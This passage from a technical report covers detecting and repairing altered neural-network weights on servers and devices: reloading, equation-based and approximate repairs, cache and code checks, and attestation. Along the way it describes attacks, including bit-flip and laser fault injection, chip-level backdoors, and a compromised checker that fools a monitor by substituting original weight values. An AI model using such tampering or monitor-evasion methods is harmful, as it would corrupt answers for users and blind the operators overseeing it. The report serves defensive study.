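| 7. Review earlier answers | Up to as much computing as the answers took | Users keep relying on wrong answers |

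After an alarm, a server should cancel its current requests so that another replica can restart them. Operators usually let a server finish its requests before taking it out of service, but here any answer it finished would be suspect. If there is no other replica, Li and colleagues suggest halting, waiting for a clean copy or letting a secondary system take over. A network that steers a moving car can't simply halt, so its designers need a backup or one of the fast, approximate repairs described below.

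The operator has to save the GPU's memory before the program exits, because other programs may overwrite it afterwards. The test machine in *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of startup times for the inference program vLLM, had disks that could write 15 GB a second. At that speed, saving 16 GB takes about a second. If there is no time for a full copy, the most useful things to save are the altered blocks, their addresses and the hardware's error counts. A full copy includes users' conversations, so the operator should encrypt it and restrict access.

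Locating the altered weights also narrows the later review. For example, if they are all in the embedding row for a rare word, the operator only needs to review conversations that contain that word.

Replacing the weights does not correct results that the altered weights already produced. If a server overwrites its weights without restarting, its key-value cache survives, and later requests can reuse wrong results from it. A restart clears the cache in GPU memory, but some systems store it elsewhere. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Beluga, in which GPUs on several servers share one cache in a common pool of memory. In such a system, the operator has to delete everything the altered replica wrote to the cache since its last successful check, or healthy replicas may use it. Processing the deleted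 prompts again takes little time. In *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026), a running model took 0.08 to 0.81 seconds to begin answering a prompt of length 1,000.

The review covers all answers from the exposure window, plus those given before the replica stopped. The window could include about 1,200 answers with a check every minute or 1.7 million with a daily check. A trusted copy of the model can score each stored answer in one pass, as in Token-DiFR, and people can then review the answers that contain very unlikely words. This could miss a planted falsehood to which the intact model also assigns a fairly high probability, so for important questions the operator should generate a new answer and compare it with the stored one. The review requires the service to keep its answers and record which replica gave each one.

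### How long a full reload takes

A full reload undoes any persistent change to the working copy if the source is correct and the loader writes every byte. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured loading times for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion weights, 149 GB) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion weights, 805 GB) on a server with four Nvidia GB300 GPUs. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the file sizes. They assume that the download uses the full speed of the network, and they exclude the time to load the file afterwards.

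| Source | Loader | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | SafeTensors, the usual one | 30.8 s | 116.8 s |
| Disk | InstantTensor | 20.1 s | 72.9 s |
| Host memory | SafeTensors | 17.7 s | 67.4 s |
| Host memory | InstantTensor | 14.8 s | 45.8 s |
| Host memory | FlashBoot | 0.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Another GPU in the same rack | FlashBoot | 0.06 s | 0.3 s |
| Network, 100 gigabits a second | Download only | 12 s | 64 s |
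| Network, 10 gigabits a second | Download only | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |

The ordinary loaders are slow even from host memory because they move tens of thousands of matrices one by one. FlashBoot packs all the weights into one contiguous region and copies it in bulk. The 2.1 seconds it takes to load V4-Pro doesn't include reading the weights from disk, which takes about a minute and normally happens while the rest of the program starts. To repair a model that quickly, an operator would have to keep a spare copy of the weights in host memory at all times. V4-Pro takes up 868 GB in GPU memory, more than its file size, because each of the four GPUs needs its own copy of some weights.

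Checking the reloaded weights can take longer than loading them. Four GPUs working in parallel would need about 2.4 seconds to hash V4-Pro at the rate implied by *Sentry*, about 11 milliseconds per gigabyte.

Copying from another GPU is the fastest method, but it also copies any errors. When Zhu and colleagues load weights onto several machines at once, each machine copies from the one before it, so an altered weight in the first would reach all of them. All eight copies in their test matched the first machine exactly, which shows that the copying was accurate but not that the first machine's weights were correct. Before using this method for repairs, an operator should read back the weights on the source machine.

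Restarting the whole program takes longer than loading the weights. Yuan and colleagues measured about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for models with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for models with more than 400 billion. Kim and colleagues broke down the 74.3 seconds that vLLM needed to start Qwen2.5-7B on a server that had not run it before:

| Stage | Time |
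|---|---|
| Compiling the model for the GPU | 24.4 s |
| Starting the inference engine | 17.2 s |
| Measuring how much memory is free for the key-value cache | 12.6 s |
| Starting the process | 7.5 s |
| Loading the weights | 6.9 s |
| Everything else | 5.7 s |

Loading the weights took 5% to 11% of the startup time for the six models in this study, which had up to 14 billion weights. *Breaking the Ice* gives a similar 7% to 10%. The share can be larger for bigger models. For a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, Yuan and colleagues found that the stage that includes loading took 58 of the 107 seconds of startup.

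For small models, overwriting the weights in place therefore avoids about 90% of the delay. Doing so is reasonable after a single bit flip caused by hardware. But if software changed the weights, an in-place reload leaves that software running. The malicious library in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's demonstration, for example, could repeat its edit immediately. After an unexplained change, the operator should start the model on another machine.

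Some techniques for faster startup can interfere with repair. Kim and colleagues cut startup to between 11 and 21 seconds by having the first server put its weights and compiled code in a shared memory pool for the others. An error in the pool would reach every server that starts from it. *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving models in GPU memory after use so that the next start can reuse them. A loader of this kind might reuse the altered weights when an operator tries to repair a model. The readback after the repair would detect both problems.

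### Reloading only the damaged part

With a hash tree, the operator can trace the damage to blocks of 8,192 bytes and overwrite only those. Even replacing a whole 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights means copying just 34 MB, which takes about half a millisecond over a link that carries 64 GB a second. The server has to pause between forward passes during the copy so that none of them uses a half-written matrix.

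The replacement bytes must have the same layout as the weights in memory. Zhu and colleagues prepare a file whose bytes are already in the GPU's order, so a damaged block is at the same position in the file and in GPU memory. With an ordinary file, the operator has to convert or split the affected matrix exactly as the loader did.

A partial reload restores the weights as exactly as a full one if the check that located the damage covers every weight. If the alarm came from a check like HASHTAG, which covers only some layers, the operator should hash the whole model before returning it to service.

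*BitFlipScope*, by Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), locates damage by giving the same input to the altered model and a clean copy. A language model consists of repeated units, each of which adds its result to a list of numbers and passes the list on. The method finds the first unit after which the two models' lists differ by more than rounding error would cause. It then finds the part of that unit that differs most, hashes the matrices there, and compares weight by weight any matrices whose hashes don't match. For a model with 16 units, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.88 billion. Replacing the damaged matrix restored the original accuracy in every test.

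Karamat and colleagues argue that comparing and replacing all the weights is often impractical, because large models are slow to move and stored copies can be corrupt too. The risk of corruption is a good reason to verify the stored copy. The difficulty of moving large models has less force as an objection if the operator recorded digests in advance, because the operator can compare digests without moving the weights. Digests also reveal changes too small to affect the values passed between units. *BitFlipScope* is more useful when an operator has a clean copy but no digests for the weights in memory.

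### Solving for the original weights

LM-Fix can rebuild damaged weights without a clean copy of the model. Before deployment, Tahmasivand and colleagues multiply each weight matrix by a set of known inputs and record the results. If some weights change later, these results provide equations for the original values.

The small layer from the earlier examples stores the integers 20, −5 and −60 for output 1, and 30, 40 and 10 for output 2. Suppose the operator records each row's result for the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3), and the sum of each column. The top bits of 20 and −5 then flip, turning them into −108 and 123.

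| Test | Recorded result | Result after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 with (1, 1, 1) | −45 | −45 |
| Row 1 with (1, 2, 3) | −170 | −42 |
| Row 2 with (1, 1, 1) | 80 | 80 |
| Row 2 with (1, 2, 3) | 140 | 140 |
| Column 1 | 50 | −78 |
| Column 2 | 35 | 163 |
| Column 3 | −50 | −50 |

The mismatches are in row 1 and in columns 1 and 2, so the damaged weights are the first two in row 1. If a and b are their original values, and the third weight is still −60, the recorded results require that

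a + b − 60 = −45

a + 2b − 180 = −170.

These simplify to a + b = 15 and a + 2b = 10, so b is −5 and a is 20. The input (1, 1, 1) alone would not have been enough, because the two flips cancel in that test.

LM-Fix does the same with larger matrices. When its test input detects a fault, it clears the processor's cache and repeats the test, in case the error was only there. If the fault remains, it compares each layer's output with a stored one to find the damaged layers, searches those layers for the rows and columns that don't match, and solves the equations. It then answers the user's prompt again. LM-Fix treats the bits of every weight as a whole number (0.5 in FP16 becomes 14,336), which avoids rounding errors and lets the repair recover the original bits exactly.

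Two recorded results per row are enough to solve for two unknown weights in that row. LM-Fix records enough to recover up to 50 weights per layer, which takes 1.9% to 5% more memory, or 0.3 to 0.8 GB for a 16 GB model. LM-Fix can't undo an edit like Stealthium's, which can change all 4,096 weights in a row, because 50 equations aren't enough to solve for that many unknowns. It also depends on the recorded results being correct, so they need the same protection as any other reference.

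Tahmasivand and colleagues report that the repair is over 100 times faster than reloading the model, whether from a local disk or a remote server. It also recovered the weights after every attack they reproduced from two earlier papers. The speed advantage would be much smaller compared with a loader like FlashBoot, which is up to 50 times as fast as the best earlier loader. The method is most useful for a small device with no local copy of the model and a poor network connection.

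### Approximate repairs

RADAR's repair is faster but does not restore the original weights. When a group fails its check, the processor sets every weight in the group to zero. In a group with the weights 5, −12, 40 and 7, flipping the top bit of −12 gives 116, an error of 128. Setting the group to zero leaves errors of 5, 12, 40 and 7. Most trained weights are close to zero, so zeroing a group usually does much less harm than leaving one very wrong weight in place.

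Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of two image classifiers after five or ten chosen flips, and again after this repair. The results here are for groups that each combine weights from different parts of a layer.

| Network | Flips | Accuracy when intact | After the attack | Group size | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 69.79% | 5.66% | 128 | 67.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 128 | 66.33% |
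| ResNet-18 | 10 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 512 | 60.69% |
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 8 | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 32 | 61.32% |

The abstract reports a recovered accuracy above 69% for ResNet-18, but the best result in the paper's table for ten flips is 66.33%. Smaller groups preserve more accuracy because the repair removes fewer correct weights, but they need more check bits. For ResNet-18, groups of 128 need about 22 KB, four times as much as groups of 512. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from flips that RADAR missed.

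*BitFlipScope* also has a method for models with no clean copy. It strengthens or weakens one unit at a time and measures how much the model's errors on a set of questions change. If h is the list of numbers that enters a unit and F(h) is the unit's result, the next unit receives

h + αF(h),

where α is normally 1. The method tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4. A damaged unit stands out because small changes in α affect the errors far more than they do for other units. The repair sets α to 0 for that unit, so the model skips it.

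One damaging flip lowered a 3-billion-weight Llama model's score on the MMLU exam from 61% to 3.2%, and skipping the damaged unit raised it to 51%. An 8-billion-weight model's score fell from 69% to 3.9%, then rose to 56%. Testing 32 units with all eight values takes 256 runs through the questions, although two values, or 64 runs, seemed to be enough. Karamat and colleagues chose flips that did severe damage, so their results do not show that the method could find a subtle edit that leaves most answers unchanged.

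Neither repair restores the original model, and neither does adjusting the weights to recover performance. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space Without Gradient* (2026) used a language model to guide the repair of five damaged models, then trained them a little further. The remaining error in the weights was 11% to 40% of the original damage. For one of the models, Pythia, perplexity was 194 before the damage, 202 after the repair and 343 after the extra training. Readback would still show that all these models had been altered, and their behaviour may differ from the original in untested ways. An operator who has to use such a model should replace it as soon as a clean copy is available.

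### Repairing weights while the network runs

Some systems combine checking and repair so that the network can continue with little interruption. *SAVE*, by Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), is for small models in cars, drones, robots and satellites. It keeps an intact copy of the weights in host memory. After the GPU computes a layer, SAVE copies that layer's weights back to the host and compares them with the intact copy while the GPU works on the next layer. It also keeps a reliable copy of each layer's input, so if the weights differ, it can repeat the computation from the faulty layer instead of starting over.

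SAVE added about 8% to the running time on average and used 20% more processor time. It kept the accuracy of the image and decision models almost unchanged despite about 4,000 random bit flips. Recovery took 46% less time than with triple redundancy, which runs the network three times and takes the majority result. The design assumes that the copy in host memory is always correct, and the tests did not include deliberate attacks.

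Zheng and colleagues suggest that SAVE might also work for large language models if it protected the key-value cache. Speed would be a bigger obstacle on a server. An H100 can read its weights about 50 times as fast as it can copy them to the host, so comparing every weight on every pass would make a large model roughly 50 times slower.

SANAI can also correct errors using the check bits hidden in a model's weights. Its code can correct up to 12 errors per block, and each block covers only 12 weights, so an attack that flips only the top bit of each weight can never cause more errors than the code can correct. Rahaman and colleagues tested this with an attack that flipped about 1.17 million top bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack lowered the model's MMLU score from 71.0% to 23.6%, and the repair returned it to 71.0%. The repair also fully reversed SilentStriker's damage to the score.

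The repair covers only the top four bits of each weight in the protected layers. Without extra memory, SANAI can protect at most about 48% of a model's weights. In a test on ResNet-18, it protected 10% of the weights and corrected every damaged block among them after 500 bit flips, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because other flips had damaged the rest of the network.

If a block has more errors than the code can handle, an automatic correction may change it to another wrong value without warning. This happened in 44% to 47% of such blocks when Rahaman and colleagues considered an error-correcting hardware version. Their hardware checker therefore only raises an alarm and leaves correction to software. The operator should hash the weights after either kind of correction.

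### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Weights afterwards | What it needs | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reload | Exact | A verified copy | Any change, including edits to whole matrices |
| Partial reload | Exact, if the check covers every weight | A verified copy and a check that locates the damage | A few bit flips |
| LM-Fix | Exact for up to 50 damaged weights per layer | 1.9–5% more memory | Devices that are slow to reload |
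| SAVE | Exact | A full copy in host memory | Small models that must keep running |
| SANAI | Exact top bits in protected layers | The secret key and mostly intact check bits | Many flips with no clean copy at hand |
| RADAR | Suspect groups set to zero | Check bits for each group | Image classifiers that cannot wait |
| *BitFlipScope* without a clean copy | One damaged unit skipped | Questions with known answers | Severe damage when no clean copy exists |

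For a language model on a server, a full or partial reload is usually the best choice. It needs no special preparation of the model, it restores the exact weights, and the operator can confirm the result with a hash.

### Reloading on a timer

An operator could also reload the weights at regular intervals without checking them. Each reload removes bit flips and edits from the working copy, including changes that a weak check would miss. If a change is equally likely at any time, a daily reload leaves it in place for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. More frequent reloads shorten this period but take the model out of service more often. The table assumes that a full restart takes 74.3 seconds, as it does for Qwen2.5-7B.

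| Reload interval | Average time a change remains | Share of time out of service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.09% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 12% |

Hashing all the weights every minute would take about 0.3% of the time and detect a change after 30 seconds on average. Timed reloading is therefore a poor substitute for readback on most servers. It makes more sense on a simple device that can't compute hashes but can restart when nobody is using it.

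Periodic reloading also works badly where bit flips are frequent. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 million flips a day in one satellite. At a steady rate, memory would contain an average of 8 million flips over time with daily reloads, and more than 5,000 with reloads every minute.

If an attacker who still has access needs two minutes to alter the weights again, a daily reload gives users a correct model for only two minutes a day. Reloading may place the weights at different addresses. This could slow an attacker who relies on particular weak memory cells, but not one whose software can find the weights by name.

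The most serious drawback of reloading is that it overwrites the evidence. Nobody learns that the weights were wrong, so nobody reviews the model's answers, replaces the faulty memory or looks for an intruder. Hashing the weights just before each reload largely solves this, because the operator can save a copy of the memory's contents if the hash doesn't match.

### When a repair fails or the damage returns

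If the weights still don't match after a reload, or match at first and change again later, the cause is still present. The position of the error helps identify the cause. The operator should record both the weight's name and its physical address, because a reload can put the same weight in a different memory cell.

| What readback shows | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A mismatch straight after each reload, always in the same memory cell | A permanent fault | Stop using that memory, or replace the card |
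| A mismatch straight after each reload, in the same weight on every machine | A bad source or a faulty loader | Verify the file again and load it with known good software |
| A match at first, then an error in the same cell | A weak cell, or Rowhammer | Move the model to a card that no other customer shares |
| A match at first, then an error in the same weight at a new address | An attacker who selects weights | Isolate the machine |
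| A match at first, then errors in scattered cells and rising error counts | Failing memory, or Rowhammer | Move the model and review which programs were running |

A simple test can confirm a stuck cell. Suppose the operator writes 00000101 and reads back 00000001, so the third bit from the right has changed from 1 to 0. The operator then writes the opposite pattern, 11111010, and reads it back correctly, because that bit should now be 0. If repeating the test gives the same results, the cell is stuck at 0. Both patterns are necessary because either one alone can miss a stuck cell. The hardware can then take the page or row containing the cell out of use.

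If the source copy is wrong, reloading from it will not repair the weights. The operator should hash the file twice, once through a normal read and once directly from the disk, because the error may be only in the operating system's cached copy. If the disk copy is also wrong, the operator needs a new copy of the signed release. The operator should also check the spare copy in host memory and any shared memory pool.

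Automatic repair needs a limit on the number of attempts. LM-Fix sends administrators an urgent alert if a fault persists, so that the system doesn't keep repeating repairs. A reasonable rule is to try one reload on the same card and, if that fails, move the model to another. Without a limit, an attacker could keep the service offline by repeatedly triggering repairs. If each restart takes 160 seconds and the attacker needs another minute to alter a weight, the replica is out of service about 73% of the time.

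If an attacker may still be present, the operator should disconnect the machine but keep its disks and saved memory for investigation. The replacement machine needs a freshly installed operating system, verified packages, and firmware from a trusted source, since malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation. The attacker may also have read secrets on the old machine, so the operator should change the passwords and access keys it held, the keys for any check values, and the test prompts. Otherwise the attacker could return and design a change that the old checks would miss.

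## Tampering that readback and reloading miss

Readback checks whether the stored weights match the reference at that moment. A network can pass this check and still give wrong answers, because its answers also depend on the circuits, the program code and cached results from earlier computations. The reference itself may also be wrong. Reading back the weights faster or more thoroughly doesn't help in any of these cases.

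Two other gaps come from how machines run the check, and better engineering could narrow them. A change can appear and disappear between two checks, and an attacker can take over the checking program.

| What is wrong | Check that could help | Could better readback of the weights find it? |
|---|---|---|
| One computation, or one read of a weight | Repeating the computation, or a sum check | No |
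| Cached results | A hash of each cached block | No |
| Program code | A hash of the code, and test inputs | No |
| A circuit in the chip | Inspecting the chip, or comparing its outputs with other hardware | No |
| The model, before anyone recorded the reference | An earlier reference, or a scan for backdoors | No |
| The weights, for a short time | A hardware log of writes, or checks at the moment of use | Yes |
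| The checking program | Separate hardware, attestation or outside monitoring | Partly |

### Faults that last for one computation

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result and the hardware reports no error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that even rare cases matter in very large GPU clusters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that storage faults are generally easier to detect than these errors, because storage systems have error-correcting codes and other integrity checks. A wrong multiplication leaves no wrong value in memory for a later check to find.

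In a deployed network, a fault in a calculation affects only the answer being computed. During training, its effect can last because the program uses the wrong result to update the weights. According to Xia and colleagues, Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks.

Their defence computes one sensitive part of each layer twice and compares short fingerprints of the two results. This part determines how strongly each token attends to the others, and faults there caused little immediate disturbance but the largest lasting damage. For most other computations, the defence compares machines holding the same weights and looks for one whose numbers grow unusually. It then repeats any suspect step. The full defence increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76% for two models of about a billion weights or fewer. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026),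 in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, likewise found that repeating the latest training step after an alarm effectively limited the harm in models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

An operator can also run each input twice and compare the outputs, but this doubles the computation. Sum checks on matrix products detect the same kind of error with far less extra computation.

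Repetition works only if the fault doesn't recur. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) used a laser to cause faults in a microcontroller that ran small networks from flash memory. The laser turned some 0s into 1s as the processor read the weights, but the weights stored in memory stayed correct. The paper takes this explanation from earlier experiments by Colombier and Menu on the same kind of memory.

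In a laboratory security test, five wrong bits reduced a network's accuracy from 96% to 30%, about what guessing would achieve among three species of iris. The network had only four neurons in its hidden layer, and the team had to remove part of the chip's packaging to expose the chip.

The team timed the laser to the network's reads, so the same bits were wrong in every run. Repeating an input would have given the same wrong answer, and a readback between runs would have found no wrong bits. The attack would look like a defective chip to an operator.

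A sum check can still detect the fault because it uses the results the network computed. In the small layer from the earlier examples, the first weight is 0.20, stored as 20, or 00010100. If the processor reads the top bit as 1, it gets −108 and uses a weight of −1.08. For the input (1, 2, 0), the column sums predict a total of 1.20, but the outputs add up to −0.08. The difference of 1.28 reveals the fault even though the stored weight is correct. The check would fail only if the laser also changed the column sums in a way that cancelled the error.

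### Errors in cached results

A flipped bit in the key-value cache can change a language model's answers even when every weight matches the reference. Many services store the system prompt's keys and values once and share that copy among all users. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in such a copy. The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests, and flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions almost always left the text coherent.

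They then measured how often the changed answers were wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped one bit at a time in the cache of Qwen3-8B and looked at questions that the model had answered correctly before the flip. These are the results for the highest fraction bit:

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 13% | 0.29% |
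| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |

Most of the answers that changed on the programming and reasoning tasks were still correct. The flip mainly harmed answers to questions that the intact model sometimes gets wrong. On trivia, these questions made up 11% of the total and accounted for all the harm. On the reasoning task, merely changing which requests the GPU processed together made 1.5% of the answers wrong, so an operator who watched only the outputs could easily mistake the flip for ordinary variation.

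The researchers also gave the model a system prompt that forbade medical advice. In 12 of 2,670 trials, the model refused as required but then made a medical claim, for example that redness can indicate an infection that needs treatment.

To detect changes to cached blocks, the server records a hash of each block when it is complete and checks the hash before each reuse. If the hash doesn't match, the server recomputes the block from the weights. In the earlier study, this detected all 120 flips with no false alarms. The check misses a flip that occurs after it runs but before the GPU reads the block. It also can't detect an error in the original computation, because no reference exists from before deployment.

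The check did not measurably slow the test machine, but that machine's processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, the slowdown depends on whether the main processor or the GPU does the hashing. For this model, a 1,000-token prompt fills 62 blocks of about 2.4 MB each, or 146 MB. Hashing them could take the main processor 0.44 seconds at the slowest rate in *Sentry*, which is longer than some servers need to process the prompt again. A GPU would take about 2 milliseconds.

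Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can tamper with a chosen block of a shared prompt on a real machine. vLLM's maintainers declined a patch that would have added the check because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

### Changes to program code

A flipped bit in the program that runs a neural network can turn one instruction into another, even when the weights are unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, flipped a single bit in library code that the main machine-learning frameworks share. Four types of image classifier then did no better than guessing. The attack evaded all known defences, which generally examine the model rather than the code that runs it.

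Networks that a compiler has turned into standalone programs have the same weakness. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), tested 16 such programs. An average of 1.4 bit flips reduced a program's accuracy to that of random guessing, and the attacker didn't need to know the weights. Storing the weights as integers, which limits the damage from flips in the weights themselves, gave no protection. They call a comprehensive defence an open problem.

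Code is easy to hash because it is small. BITSHIELD, a related study by Chen and colleagues, lists code sizes for 13 compiled networks, ranging from about 43 KB to about 333 KB. A mid-sized language model, by comparison, has 16 GB of weights. An operator who already reads back the weights can add the code to the same scan with almost no extra work. The scan should include shared libraries as well as the main program.

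The checking routine is itself code that an attacker can change. In a compiled network, one bit flip can make the program skip the comparison. BITSHIELD therefore stores some of the numbers that its check needs in scrambled form and uses a checksum of the code to unscramble them. If the code changes, the checksum changes, so the numbers come out wrong and the check raises an alarm. BITSHIELD stopped 97.51% of attacks by people who knew how it worked, and added 2.47% to the running time. An operator can get a similar benefit by running the check from a separate program or machine.

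Test inputs also work well here. About 80% of the flips that ruined a compiled classifier made it assign most inputs to a single category. Two test inputs from different categories would usually expose such a fault, since one fixed answer can't be right for both. Detecting subtler changes to code could take many more inputs.

Reloading the weights doesn't repair altered code. The operator has to restart the program from verified files, and may have to reboot the machine if the error is in the operating system's cached copy of a library.

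Ordinary software bugs can have the same effect without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. The other two affected how the software generated tokens, and one of them put stray Thai and Chinese characters in responses. One of these two bugs appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

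The routing bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. At that rate, a tester would need to send 574 independent requests for a 99% chance that at least one reached a wrong server (1 − 0.992⁵⁷⁴ is about 0.99). At the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, 27 would have been enough. The requests had to come from separate conversations, because later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

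### Hidden circuits in the chip

A dishonest manufacturer can build the fault into the hardware. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between an image classifier and the custom chip that runs it. The attack changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually large values when a picture contains a certain pattern. One hidden circuit detects those values, and another pushes the classifier's output towards the attacker's chosen category.

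The simplest version of the backdoor misclassified every picture with the pattern, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. Without the malicious chip, the same weights misclassified fewer than 1% of these pictures. Two tools that scan models for backdoors found nothing, because the model alone behaves normally. The malicious circuits added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area.

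The attack applies to custom chips for devices such as cameras and cars, and the paper excludes ordinary GPUs and CPUs. The researchers simulated the hardware, and they acknowledge that incidents involving AI chips have not been widespread.

If the buyer trained the model and kept a copy, readback could reveal the altered neurons. Amgain and colleagues consider readback practically impossible on a finished device, because the weights may be built into the chip or the configuration may be encrypted. A buyer could require a way to read the weights, but a manufacturer willing to add one hidden circuit could add another that returns the expected bytes during readback.

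Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would combine inspection of the finished silicon with monitoring of the model's internal behaviour at runtime. Inspection is hard because the circuits are so small. Testing the chip before use is unlikely to find the trigger pattern, and some versions of the trigger stay inactive until the chip has processed a set number of inputs.

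A simpler form of monitoring would run the same weights on hardware from another maker and compare the categories the two machines assign. Since the model is almost always right without the malicious circuits, the machines would disagree whenever the backdoor operated. This works only if the second machine processes the triggering input. If it checks a random 1% of inputs, a single triggered picture has a 99% chance of going unchecked. A system that controls access to a building might therefore check every decision, while a wildlife camera could check only a sample.

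### A model altered before anyone recorded the reference

If someone alters a model before the operator records the reference, the reference contains the alteration. Every comparison then succeeds, and every reload restores the tampered weights. A better hash doesn't help, because a match shows only that the weights have not changed since the operator recorded the reference.

The operator can reduce the risk by using a reference from earlier in the model's history. A digest that the publisher signed at the end of training will expose changes made during storage, download or conversion. It can't expose a backdoor the publisher trained into the model, or a silent hardware fault that corrupted the weights during training, because in those cases a correct final version may never have existed.

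The remaining checks examine behaviour. Some scan for small patterns that make a classifier change its answer, and others look for suspicious inputs while the network runs. According to Help Net Security, the input checks nearly always caught the HAMLOCK team's trigger when it activated an ordinary backdoor in the weights, but did little better than chance when the backdoor relied on hidden circuits. These results concern image classifiers and one kind of trigger, so a clean scan is weaker evidence for a language model, where a trigger could be any of countless phrases.

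If a scan finds a backdoor, the operator needs a different model or a version from before the alteration. Further training may weaken a backdoor in the weights, but the resulting model has no trusted reference.

### Changes shorter than the interval between checks

An attacker who can write to memory can alter a weight, wait for the model to give some wrong answers, and restore the original value. Suppose the change lasts five seconds and the server checks all its weights once a minute. At 20 requests a second, the model would give 100 suspect answers in that time. If the attacker doesn't know when the checks happen, there is a 1 in 12 chance that a check catches the change. If the attacker does this ten times, the chance of being caught at least once is 58%.

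Random timing helps only if the attacker can't see a check coming. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020) point out in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* that malware on a device can detect an incoming check request and erase itself before the check begins. TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use") is the gap between verifying something and relying on it.

RATA adds a small circuit that records when anything last wrote to the protected memory. Software on the device can't change this record, and each check includes it in the signed result. If the record shows a write at 14:05 that nobody planned, the verifier can detect the change even if the memory is correct again by 14:06. RATA also makes checks faster, because the device doesn't need to hash the memory again if nothing has written to it since the last successful check.

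De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built RATA for microcontrollers with a few tens of kilobytes of program memory. An accelerator could use the same idea if its memory controller recorded writes to the addresses that hold the weights. Such writes should be rare between updates. This record would miss Rowhammer flips, which involve no write to the altered cell, but the flips normally last long enough for readback to find them.

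A device without such a circuit can measure itself more often than anyone collects the results. *ERASMUS* (2017) describes a device that stores a series of timestamped measurements for later collection. Malicious software can delete or alter a stored measurement but can't forge one, so a missing or invalid measurement is evidence of tampering. The device must prevent the software from resetting its clock, because otherwise the software could replace a measurement that reveals it with a clean one taken later. ERASMUS shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed, while RATA leaves no such window for changes made by writing to memory. Hardware can also catch short-lived changes by computing a check value as it fetches each weight.

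### Checkers on a compromised machine

A program that hashes the weights is of little use if an attacker controls the machine it runs on, because the attacker can make it report the correct digest whatever the memory contains. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes a common version of this attack in which the machine keeps a copy of the correct data and presents it during each check.

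The usual countermeasure is a nonce, a random number that the monitor sends with each request. The machine has to hash the nonce together with the weights, so it can't reuse an old digest. But it can still compute a new digest from a clean copy of the weights, such as the file on disk. An attacker who changed a single 16-bit weight doesn't need the file. The altered checker can store the original value in two bytes and substitute it while reading the rest of the memory. This would take almost no extra time, so the monitor couldn't detect it by timing the reply.

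The check therefore needs a component that the attacker doesn't control. In the design that RATA builds on, protected memory holds the hashing code and its secret key, and a circuit resets the device if other software interferes. In a server, a separate processor running its own software could read the GPU's memory and report to the monitor. A data processing unit is the obvious candidate, but Eclypsium named it as one of the routes for attack, since the access that lets it check the weights may also let it change them. A processor that can read the weights but not write to them would be safer.

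Better engineering can make the trusted component smaller and easier to inspect, but it can't remove the need for one. Someone has to trust the circuit that computes the hash, the key that signs it and the machine that compares it with the reference.

### What attestation covers

Attestation is a signed report from the hardware about what a machine is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, with a chain of certificates leading back to the manufacturer. A customer can verify the report before sending any data. The software on the machine can't forge the signature unless it obtains the hardware's key.

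An Nvidia GPU's report has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). It also identifies the driver and the firmware version, so that the verifier can look up the correct hashes from Nvidia. The hashes can expose altered firmware, but they reveal little about the weights, which a program loads later.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to language models on a server with Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100. Its software measures the model and other inputs, and the hardware includes the measurements in its signed report. Common operations took less than 11% longer. When a dataset fits in protected memory, the system hashes it only once, during loading, on the grounds that nothing outside that memory can tamper with it afterwards.

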